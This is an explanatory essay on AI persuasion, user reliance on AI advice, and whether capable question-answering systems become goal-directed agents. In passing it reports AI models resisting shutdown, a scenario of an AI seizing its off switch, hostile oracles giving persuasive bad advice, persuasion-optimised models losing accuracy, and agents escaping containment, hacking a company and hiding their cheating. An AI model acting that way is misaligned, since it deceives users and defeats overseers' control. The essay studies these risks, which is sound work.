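In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models, and compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument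 to the individual added less than one point.

Comparing the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Unfortunately, several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models send whichever reply another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
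| Open models learn to imitate successful conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the version from August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama has instructions to invent facts | No clear change | −2.5 |

The first row describes a real version of the system imagined earlier, which tests ten warnings before sending one. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Its claims became slightly less accurate, although nobody had instructed it to say false things.

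The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Inventing more of them didn't increase persuasion, and among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. A system can avoid them without losing much influence, but listeners' reactions give it no incentive to do so.

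*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI's own prompts and suggested replies narrowed the gap, but the gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

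Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Thirteen groups is a small number for a correlation, but the pattern fits the earlier results.

The same research shows that persuasion can change what people do. When people had a £1 bonus to keep or give to Save the Children, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. This is the best evidence here that a system aiming to prompt action prompts more of it. But Claude's instructions were mainly to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so even this result doesn't separate the effect of persuading people from the effect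 of informing them. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. The effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

What persuades people therefore differs from what helps the patient. The patient needs the one or two facts that matter for tonight's decision, and 37 claims about a medicine would be as hard to use as the leaflet. Rewarding a medical chatbot for changing patients' minds would push it towards longer and less reliable answers.

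### Helping people decide when to believe an answer

If a system doesn't try to be convincing, people need some other way to judge its answers. Researchers want people to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which they call "appropriate reliance". Raising or lowering people's trust in a system is much easier than getting them to trust it at the right times.

Sources that people can check are the most promising substitute. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations alone did worse in the same experiments, increasing reliance on right and wrong answers alike, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). By the test suggested earlier, a fluent explanation is closer to a confident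 tone than to evidence.

But sources can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

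When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34.0% if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a source can seemingly make a wrong answer convincing to someone who has looked at the source and is trained to judge it.

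*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to evidence can reduce overreliance even though few people inspect them. This is slightly worrying, because people who react to a link without opening it would react the same way to a bad one. A short quotation from the drug database beside the warning would probably help the patient more than a list of references.

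A record of past accuracy is harder to fake, but people have to be able to see it. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the correct answer after each question learned to follow the more reliable assistants more. Without this feedback, an assistant's record made no clear difference to whether people followed it. Patients rarely get such feedback. Someone who separates two medicines and feels fine can't tell whether the warning was necessary, so somebody else has to keep the record and publish it. Earlier research described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) suggests that people would use it, because a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust much more than the confidence score beside each prediction.

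Stating uncertainty has a more mixed record. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt in the first person, which helps when the answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment where 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without giving it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Some people became more confident after deciding badly. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that measures like these often slow people down.

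On the other side, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* mentions a study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI seemed more confident than it was. This makes sense if the AI is usually right and people are too reluctant to listen. But it is persuasion in the worrying sense, because false confidence makes wrong answers more persuasive too. It would also stop working once people noticed that the AI was right only 70% of the time when it said it was 90% sure.

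The remaining substitute is to let people choose how much detail they get. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes a briefing system that gives a short summary, marks how confident it is about each point, and expands any part the reader clicks on. The idea has not been tested. The conspiracy experiments offer some indirect support, since cutting the AI's replies by half did no measurable harm. But people may not ask for more detail. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A severe interaction therefore belongs in the summary, where readers can see it without clicking.

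None of these substitutes guarantees that the patient will believe a true warning and ignore a false one. Greater persuasive skill wouldn't guarantee that either, because it would make the patient more likely to believe either kind.

### An adviser who may want you to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment that isolates the problem. A chess player gets advice from an oracle that plays far better than they do. Some of these oracles aim to help the player win, and others aim to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind they have. The odds are bad enough that ignoring the advice would be better than always following it.

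A hostile oracle can't suggest obviously terrible moves, because the player would stop listening, so it needs moves that look good and turn out badly later. Less obviously, having to persuade can make a friendly oracle's advice worse, because the best move in a position can look bizarre to a human. To win the player's trust, the oracle may need to suggest a weaker move that looks stronger.

The friendly oracle can't talk its way out of this, because the hostile one can say anything it says. Bayes' rule shows why:

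New odds that it is friendly = old odds × P(message if friendly) / P(message if hostile)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the oracle is friendly, and it sends a warm, confident and well-argued message. If a hostile oracle would be just as likely to send that message, the fraction equals 1 and the chance stays at 40%. Now suppose the player can check the advice with a method that passes 90% of friendly suggestions and 20% of hostile ones. If the advice passes, the odds go from 40:60 to 36:12, so the check raises the chance that the oracle is friendly to 75%.

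Users can sometimes check an answer by reasoning through it. If the oracle gives a forced checkmate in three moves, a chess player can work through the moves. But many good moves have no short justification, and most patients can't verify a drug interaction by thinking about it. They have to rely on a source the system doesn't control, such as an independent database, a pharmacist or a published audit.

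Miller and colleagues suggest measuring how probable it must be that the oracle is friendly before the player does better by listening to it. They would have the player choose a move before hearing any advice, to show whether the advice changed anything. They also suggest letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player. The paper reports no results, so it doesn't show how much good advice would help.

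Checking an oracle by its track record is easier in chess than in medicine. A hostile chess oracle that gives good moves to build trust may put the player in a winning position, which works against its own aim. A medical system designed to sell a particular drug could answer questions about headaches and sprained ankles perfectly for years without losing any sales. Its overall accuracy would look excellent, so an auditor would have to test it separately on the questions where a false or incomplete answer would help sell the drug.

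## Do hard questions require a system that pursues goals?

Warning a patient about a known drug interaction takes a lookup and a few short inferences. But if one of the drugs is new and nobody has studied the pair, a system might have to do much more to answer well. It might have to work out how the body breaks down each drug, notice that both depend on the same enzyme, think of a laboratory test, and try something else when the first result makes no sense. This looks much more like pursuing a goal.

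People who think hard questions require goals usually combine two claims. The first is that finding a hard answer takes goal-directed search inside the system. The system has to set itself subgoals, such as identifying an enzyme, and abandon approaches that fail. The second is that a system that searches this way will also come to have goals about the outside world, such as staying switched on or getting a patient to follow its advice. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A chess program, for example, searches hard for checkmate but has no goals about the room it is in. It is less clear whether the same would be true of a system that reasons about the whole world.

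### Answers that require new methods

Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that people can answer some questions only by inventing a new way to answer them. Karnofsky's planner would predict about as well as a person, only faster. Yudkowsky doubted that it could find the 20-move solutions to the Rubik's Cube. Researchers found them by working out the structure of the puzzle, inventing algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers. A system that gave better answers than people have so far would also have to do original research and write its own code.

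This is a good argument that some answers take research, and research involves a lot of goal-directed search. But the people who use an answer don't need to repeat the search. The finished program applies the method that researchers spent decades pursuing to whatever position someone enters. Once a laboratory has discovered and published an interaction, any system with access to the database can warn the patient about it.

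### Choosing what to learn from

A broader argument comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern thinks that agents will outcompete tools commercially, but also that they will be more intelligent, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, experiments and computation. Gwern finds useful choices at several levels:

- While working on an answer, a network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, spend longer on the difficult parts and look things up.
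- During training, it can pick the examples from which it will learn most.
- A program can improve a network's design by trying out alternatives.
- A system can run experiments or play games and learn from the results.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose, somewhere between 0 and 100 milligrams, at which one drug starts to block the breakdown of another. If it tests doses at random, it needs roughly 100 tests to locate this threshold to within a milligram. If it always tests the midpoint of the range that must contain the threshold, starting at 50 milligrams, it needs seven. To get within a tenth of a milligram, it needs roughly 1,000 random tests or ten midpoint tests. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). Most real problems are less tidy, but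 Gwern notes that experiments that adapt to earlier results can still beat fixed ones by 50% or more.

Some data may not exist until a system acts. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, reaching positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern also points out that records of expert behaviour rarely include the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A system that learned only from prescription records would have few examples of patients taking drug combinations that doctors know to avoid, so its predictions might be least accurate for the most dangerous combinations.

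Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match a tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also assumes that the agent has the goal its user intended, since an agent with a different goal may choose not to behave like a tool.

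The examples support the first claim to different degrees. The mechanism that lets a network concentrate on part of its input is now standard in language models, including those that only answer questions. It doesn't require predicting the effects of the answer. Choosing the next dose to test is closer to pursuing a goal, but the goal is only to find the threshold. A system could also propose the dose and leave the test to the laboratory, which would be slower but keep people in charge of the experiment.

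In 2019, Byrnes thought people could get much of the benefit of AI self-improvement from an oracle. If it wasn't capable enough, they could ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process with its successor.

### Thinking as a series of moves

Byrnes later became much more doubtful that a system without goals could invent important new ideas. He compared building an understanding of a subject to trying to win a video game. There are always many possible moves, such as looking for an analogy or asking whether a pattern holds more widely. Each move opens up others, and the system often can't tell until much later which ones were useful. Byrnes concluded that a system has to try many lines of thought and learn which kinds are useful, which amounts to reinforcement learning on its own thoughts.

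On Byrnes's view, goal-directed thinking is necessary for invention and also dangerous. Byrnes imagines an AI helping someone invent microscopes. It notices that lenses may be related to an unfamiliar area of mathematics and makes understanding that area a temporary subgoal. It rereads a linear algebra textbook because it expects this to help, and it learns over time which of its habits of thought are productive. According to Byrnes, such a system will by default also realise that controlling its own off switch would help it keep learning, and will then try to control it.

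In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes a similar change of mind. Language models were useful even though they didn't seem to choose actions for the sake of an outcome, so Gillen expected that people could use future models for research without worrying about misaligned goals. Gillen now thinks this was about right for the models of the time but wrong for models capable of research, because handling new obstacles requires choosing actions for the sake of the intended result. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that users often can't specify every step in advance, so a system that solves uncertain problems for them has to find its own subgoals, and that this same ability makes agents risky.

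These arguments make the first claim plausible for research. But a system that rereads a textbook would go on to seize its off switch only if it knew about the switch, could affect it, and valued what it might learn after finishing the current question. A system has no reason to touch the switch if it only chooses what to read or calculate next and developers reward it only for the present answer.

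Keeping a system within those limits may be difficult. One participant in an online discussion of oracles observed that a capable oracle has to identify what information it lacks and how to get it. It is hard to see how developers could train it to do this without it also learning that more computing power would let it answer faster. *Tools versus agents* also raises the possibility that developers can't produce a very capable AI without giving it goals at some stage. They would then have to remove those goals, and any that remained could turn the supposed tool into an agent that acts through its users.

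### Does success at long tasks bring wants?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute links long tasks to goals more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

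Soares argues that long tasks require wanting in this sense because unexpected problems keep disrupting plans, such as a supplier closing, an experiment failing or a program crashing. A system that turned to something else after every surprise would rarely finish anything, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its target.

Soares adds that this target may not be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system trained on long tasks might similarly end up pursuing a mix of things that happened to correlate with success during training. People who tried to shut it down would then be another obstacle to that pursuit.

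An oracle could avoid some of this by giving people a complete plan to carry out, but Soares argues that such a plan would be far too big. For a project of 20 experiments with three possible results each, the plan would have to cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. In practice, people would return to the oracle after each experiment. Soares thinks the word "oracle" is falsely reassuring in that case, because the system is steering the project in real time through instructions that people may not understand.

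Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares had conflated two meanings of "wanting". A system that is good at finding the best action for achieving X may be just as good at doing the same for Y. If so, its aim comes from the question, and people can change that aim by asking a different question. Arguments about dangerous AI usually depend on goals that people can't change so easily.

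Researchers could test whether a system is pursuing a goal by asking it to design a study that would reveal a drug interaction, and then one that would miss it, as an exercise for students learning to spot bad studies. If the system did both equally well, it would be hard to claim that it wanted the interaction to be found. The test isn't perfect, because a model that had learned to refuse suspicious requests would do badly on the second task even if it had no such goal.

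Soares is still right about combined systems like the one Tallinn described, in which a simple program repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out. Such a system will return to its target after every setback. But people can read the program and see who set the target. The system's safety depends mostly on whether the model has any targets of its own.

How developers reward a long project also matters. Another participant in the debate imagined an AI that works on six-month projects while people rate each hour of its actions by how promising they look. It would have more reason to satisfy the raters than to care about the result in six months. This might make it easier to control, but it might also achieve less. The research on flattery also shows that a system can learn to please its raters in unwelcome ways.

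Some evidence supports the first half of Soares's argument. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and measures them with small artificial tests. Models' scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other small tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits the idea that coping with change matters for long tasks, but better models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success.

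Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which models resisted shutdown when they hadn't finished their task. This looks a lot like the behaviour Soares predicted, but it can be explained without a hidden goal, since shutdown would also get in the way of the task the model had been given.

Byrnes later reviewed Soares's essay and found its main point important but not new. The review lists three ways that the ability to do long tasks might not lead to disaster. A system could want to act with integrity more than it wants to achieve its other goals. Its goal could be of a kind that never makes betraying its users look attractive. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long projects on their own, and use oracles instead. So although Byrnes thinks invention requires goal-directed thought, the review doesn't treat dangerous goals as inevitable.

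### Bounded services and written rules

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI must resemble a single mind with goals. Drexler describes AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. In this model, many services could together do almost anything a general agent could, while each one deals only with its own task.

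For the unstudied pair of medicines, one service might search the literature, another simulate the chemistry, another analyse reports of side effects, and another write up the result. Each could search extensively within its task. The chemistry service, for example, might test millions of molecular arrangements, but it would stop once it returned its result, and its developers would never reward it for what the patient did next.

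According to *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about Drexler's report, Drexler accepts that someone will probably build a self-improving general agent eventually, and that this could go very badly. He hopes that by then people will have highly capable services to help them detect and contain it.

Byrnes doubts that the hardest work divides up so neatly. On a team inventing new devices, Byrnes sketched algorithms, studied the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what the users needed. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared once the team understood the users better. A service with information only about lasers would miss the first solution, but one that used information about the whole project to choose work that advanced it would have a goal again, although that goal might still be only to produce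 a good design.

The objection is strongest for inventions where nobody knows in advance what the parts of the problem are. It matters less for routine medical questions, which already pass between pharmacists, laboratories and doctors.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own design. A competitive AI may have to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it goes, which seems to require an agent. They reply that the scaffold can do this work, by searching, querying databases and running simulations, while the Predictor stays passive. They allow the use of tools under these conditions:

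- Using the tool must improve the estimate for the current question.
- The result must reach the Predictor only as information, and new documents must first go through the step that labels who claimed what.
- Using tools must never train the Predictor to influence the world.

The Predictor's data include records of past tool use, so it can learn to forecast what a search or a test will show. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its developers should reward it for better estimates rather than for effects in the world.

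The search for the threshold dose shows how this could work. The Predictor gives the probability that the threshold lies in each part of the range, a written rule picks the dose that divides the range most evenly, and the laboratory reports the result. After seven rounds, the system has found the threshold to within a milligram, although neither the Predictor nor the rule has a goal. But this works only because somebody already knew to vary the dose. Nobody knows how to write a rule that would produce Byrnes's idea about lenses, and Bengio and colleagues say that designing an agent with tools is beyond the scope of their paper.

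A reward for better estimates can also go wrong if the tools can change things. A component might improve the estimates by making events more predictable, as with the newspaper's bank forecast. Read-only tools would prevent most of this, but they couldn't run a new experiment.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the wider disagreement about separating prediction from action. Today's agents mostly consist of a model trained on prediction, with later training, tools and control programs added, and this may be enough for long and varied work. In brains, the parts that predict aren't separate from those that control muscles and store memories, and people who think this matters expect a passive predictor to be inadequate. But brains evolved to control bodies, so how they work is only weak evidence about what answering questions requires.

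### What happened in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

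This is strong evidence that agents can find very hard answers. It doesn't prove that only agents could have found this one, because one success doesn't show that other methods would have failed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did less of the inventing, though they still did a huge amount of searching.

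The result fits the second claim less well. The problem is whether the equations can break down, and the agents produced an answer with a proof. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could mistake the 10,000 agents for an oracle. A proof checker can check the work without any information about its effects on people, so the task required no aim beyond a valid proof.

The evaluation group METR tests AI models on longer tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. By Soares's definition, these models must want things quite strongly while they work, since they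 get through many setbacks to reach a target. But METR sets the target, so the results don't show whether the models have targets of their own.

Forecasting is a good test of plain question answering because the output is just a probability. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that in a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

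Forecasting bots search for information, but they don't necessarily plan. Metaculus publishes a template that gathers news about a question, asks a model for several forecasts and takes the median. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system. One model writes search queries, others select and summarise the articles, and the system averages several forecasts. Its average squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best model that saw no news. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The news and the averaging closed about half of the gap between the model and the crowd.

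Systems like these are stationary under the definition in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, because they follow a fixed procedure. The winners of the 2026 cup may let their models direct more of the research, but the rankings alone don't show whether they do. Either way, forecasting shows that people can get expert answers about a complicated world from systems that only have to report a number.

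### Answering from memory and searching in steps

A more direct test of the first claim is to give the same model the same questions with and without search. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this in *ReAct* with PaLM, a large Google model. The model either reasoned from memory or searched Wikipedia step by step, choosing each search after reading the last result. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) gives o3's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with and without tools for browsing the web and running code. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote *BrowseComp*, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

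| Questions | Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several Wikipedia articles | PaLM | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | PaLM | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Search helped in three of the four comparisons, but only by a few points. In the fourth, PaLM did slightly worse with search on questions that combined several facts. Yao and colleagues got their best scores, 35.1% and 64.6%, by using both methods and taking a vote over repeated attempts from memory.

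BrowseComp shows more clearly how persistence can help. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to keep browsing and change its approach, scored 51.5%. Deep Research uses a stronger model than GPT-4o, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, so better reasoning explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it. When an answer is on an obscure web page, a system has to keep looking after its first searches fail.

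All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at searching. Overconfidence is still worth checking for in any system that gives advice. Deep Research was badly overconfident, with a larger gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy than any other model in the test. Wei and colleagues suggest that web access may make models more confident in wrong answers. A patient might therefore get a more accurate answer from an agent but find it harder to know when to doubt it.

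### Where the medicine question fits

The interaction is already in a database, so answering the patient's question requires no discovery, but the patient doesn't know to ask about it. Many everyday questions are like this. Someone asks how to renew a passport without knowing that their destination requires six months of validity, or how to clean a heater that the manufacturer has recalled.

Other medical questions need progressively more search:

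| Kind of question | Example | What finding the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has recorded the fact, but the user doesn't know to ask | Two familiar medicines interact | Selecting the fact and stating it |
| The fact is buried in scattered sources | A single case report links a rare ingredient to a reaction | Many searches, each depending on the last |
| The answer depends on facts only the user has | Several illnesses could explain a symptom | Asking questions in a sensible order |
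| Nobody knows yet | Two new medicines may interact | Experiments and perhaps new methods, over weeks or months |

The first claim is weak for the first row and strong for the last. For the rows in between, a system may have to pursue an aim, such as finding a source or telling two illnesses apart, but it can drop the aim once it has the answer. None of the rows requires the system to have a goal about whether the patient follows the advice. The last row is the most worrying because the work takes a long time, changes things outside the computer, and gives the system the most reasons to keep itself running.

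A hospital doesn't need one system for all four rows. Research agents could look for new interactions, with people approving each experiment and checking the results before adding them to the database. The system that talks to patients would then only need to read the database.

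## Do answering systems remain answering systems in use?

A hospital could install a system that only answers patients' questions and find, a few years later, that it in effect decides which medicines patients take. This could happen without anyone granting the system new powers, if patients stopped checking its answers. It could also happen if a programmer connected the system to software that places orders, or if the hospital had it send advice before anyone asked.

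### From an answer to an action

Gwern points out that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A pharmacist who has agreed with 5,000 recommendations in a row will probably skim the next one. People also lose the skill to check, like drivers who follow satellite navigation everywhere.

A tool can have large effects without aiming at any. Gwern's example is Google Maps, which Karnofsky chose as the model of a harmless tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic. If the program picks the quickest route for each driver separately, it can make driving in an area much worse.

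A scaffold can remove the person altogether, as Tallinn's "master" program would. Someone who runs a language model's code without reading it is doing something similar. In an online debate about oracles, one participant argued that if people act on an oracle's advice in any way, it is an agent. Another replied that an agent adjusts its outputs to how people will respond, while an oracle picks its answer by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do next.

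The reply is right about the oracle, but the combined system can still be an agent. Suppose a program queries a truthful oracle every hour about what to order so that a hospital ward doesn't run out of medicines, and then places that order. If a supplier closes, the oracle's answer changes and the program orders from another supplier. The combined system adapts to keep the ward stocked, so it passes the causal test for that goal, even though the oracle itself doesn't have the goal. The participant who defended oracles accepted that a scaffold could produce dangerous agency in this way, but was much less worried about an oracle that gives people a plan.

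### Informers and controllers

The other way to change an oracle is to put it on a timer. Ozzie Gooen, who writes about forecasting, noticed a gap in Bostrom's scheme of oracles, genies and sovereigns. A sovereign is like a genie that doesn't wait for requests, but the scheme has no name for an oracle that doesn't wait for questions. Gooen proposed two:

- An informer sends people selected information without waiting for a question. A phone that reminds its owner to join a 10:00 call is a simple informer, and YouTube's recommendations arguably are too.
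- A controller is an extreme informer. Its suggestions cover nearly every decision a person makes, and they are so good that ignoring one would, on average, leave the person worse off.

Turning an oracle into an informer is easy. A short program can query the oracle every minute about what the user most needs to know and whether it is worth an interruption. A patient about to take two medicines that interact would then get a warning without having to ask. But the program runs 1,440 times a day, so if just 1% of these checks wrongly trigger an interruption, the patient gets about 14 useless messages daily. Raising the threshold for interruptions would reduce that number but cause the program to miss more warnings.

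The oracle can stay unchanged, since the timer starts it. But somebody has to decide which messages are worth interrupting the user for, and a company could quietly apply a lower standard to those that lead to sales.

A controller can determine what happens even though it has no power to act. Gooen explains this by relative trust, meaning how much people trust the system compared with themselves. Suppose a patient makes the right choice about medicines 80% of the time, and the system's suggestions are right 81% of the time. If the patient can't tell which suggestions are wrong, the best policy is to follow all of them, so the system determines every choice despite being only one percentage point more accurate.

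That isn't necessarily bad, and in this example the patient does slightly better. Gooen expects many people to find controllers dystopian at first but thinks the details matter. People could help specify a controller's aims and might use some controllers to fix problems with others. The harm would come from trusting a controller more than it deserves. This would be hard to notice, because people who always follow the advice never find out how their own choices would have turned out. And if a million patients follow the same system, a bad update would change decisions for all of them.

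### Why competition favours agents

Besides the argument that agents learn better, Gwern makes an economic one: companies will replace tools with agents because waiting for a person is slow. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up:

Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the time that the person now takes, and s is how many times faster the software becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can at most double the firm's speed. As software improves, removing the person becomes the main way to go faster. Gwern thinks a firm may remove the person even if the AI is worse in other respects.

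Chess is Gwern's best example. In competitions that let people use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were deciding more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing the opening moves.

Gwern adds that people don't really want advice. Drivers want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a means to that.

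Chess and trading suit this argument unusually well, because chess has one clear measure of success and a lost game hurts nobody, while trading directly rewards speed. In a pharmacy, a patient who takes tablets once a day gains little from getting an answer a minute sooner. But the pharmacist's time still costs money, so some pressure remains.

Liability, by contrast, can give companies a reason to keep people involved. Suppose a pharmacy's ordering system makes one serious error in every 10,000 orders, and each error costs the pharmacy $100,000 in damages, or $10 per order on average. If a pharmacist checks each order at a cost of $5 and catches 80% of the errors, the check saves an average of $8 per order, more than it costs. If the system improves to one error in 100,000 orders, the same check saves only 80 cents and still costs $5. Liability therefore keeps people involved only while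 errors are fairly common or extremely expensive, and only if the law makes the company pay for them.

Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, suggests another reason why chatbots had so far mostly been advisers. Many decisions depend on facts that only the user has. In these cases the person decides better than the chatbot alone, and better still with the chatbot's answer. For example, a patient may know that a tablet makes them too drowsy to drive to work. Private facts also give people good reasons to depart from the advice, which protects them from controllers. This protection weakens as systems gain access to people's email, calendars and medical records.

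Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Drexler instead expects narrow services to win commercially.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Eleven years after Karnofsky proposed picturing AGI as a tool by default, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked readers of an online forum how the prediction had turned out. One commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

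This verdict seems fair. The default picture matched what came first, since ChatGPT arrived as a system that answered questions, but it didn't match what companies built next. But Karnofsky had conceded in 2012 that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, so the spread of agents refutes less of the original argument than it might seem to.

Another commenter thought the early pessimists had also made a mistake. In 2017, Soares had described how hard it would be to give a robot even a simple goal such as filling a cauldron, because the robot might flood the room to be more certain that the cauldron was full. The commenter expected that a robot run by a language model would just fill the cauldron, and would stop if asked, since ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with common sense. Someone else warned that a model could pick up agency and deception from its training text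 without being told to.

Both comments now look partly right. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. The agents understood the instructions but didn't follow them. Someone who saw only the answers they were looking for could not have detected the break-in.

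Most everyday use of chatbots is much tamer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues of ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It sorted the messages by what the user wanted:

| Type of message | What the user wants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Information or help with a decision | 49% |
| Doing | The model to carry out a task | 40% |
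| Expressing | To reflect or share feelings | 11% |

"Doing" in this study is much broader than acting in the world. It includes drafting a letter, which the user can then read, change or throw away. The model is still a tool in such cases, so the 40% figure greatly overstates how much people were using ChatGPT as an agent.

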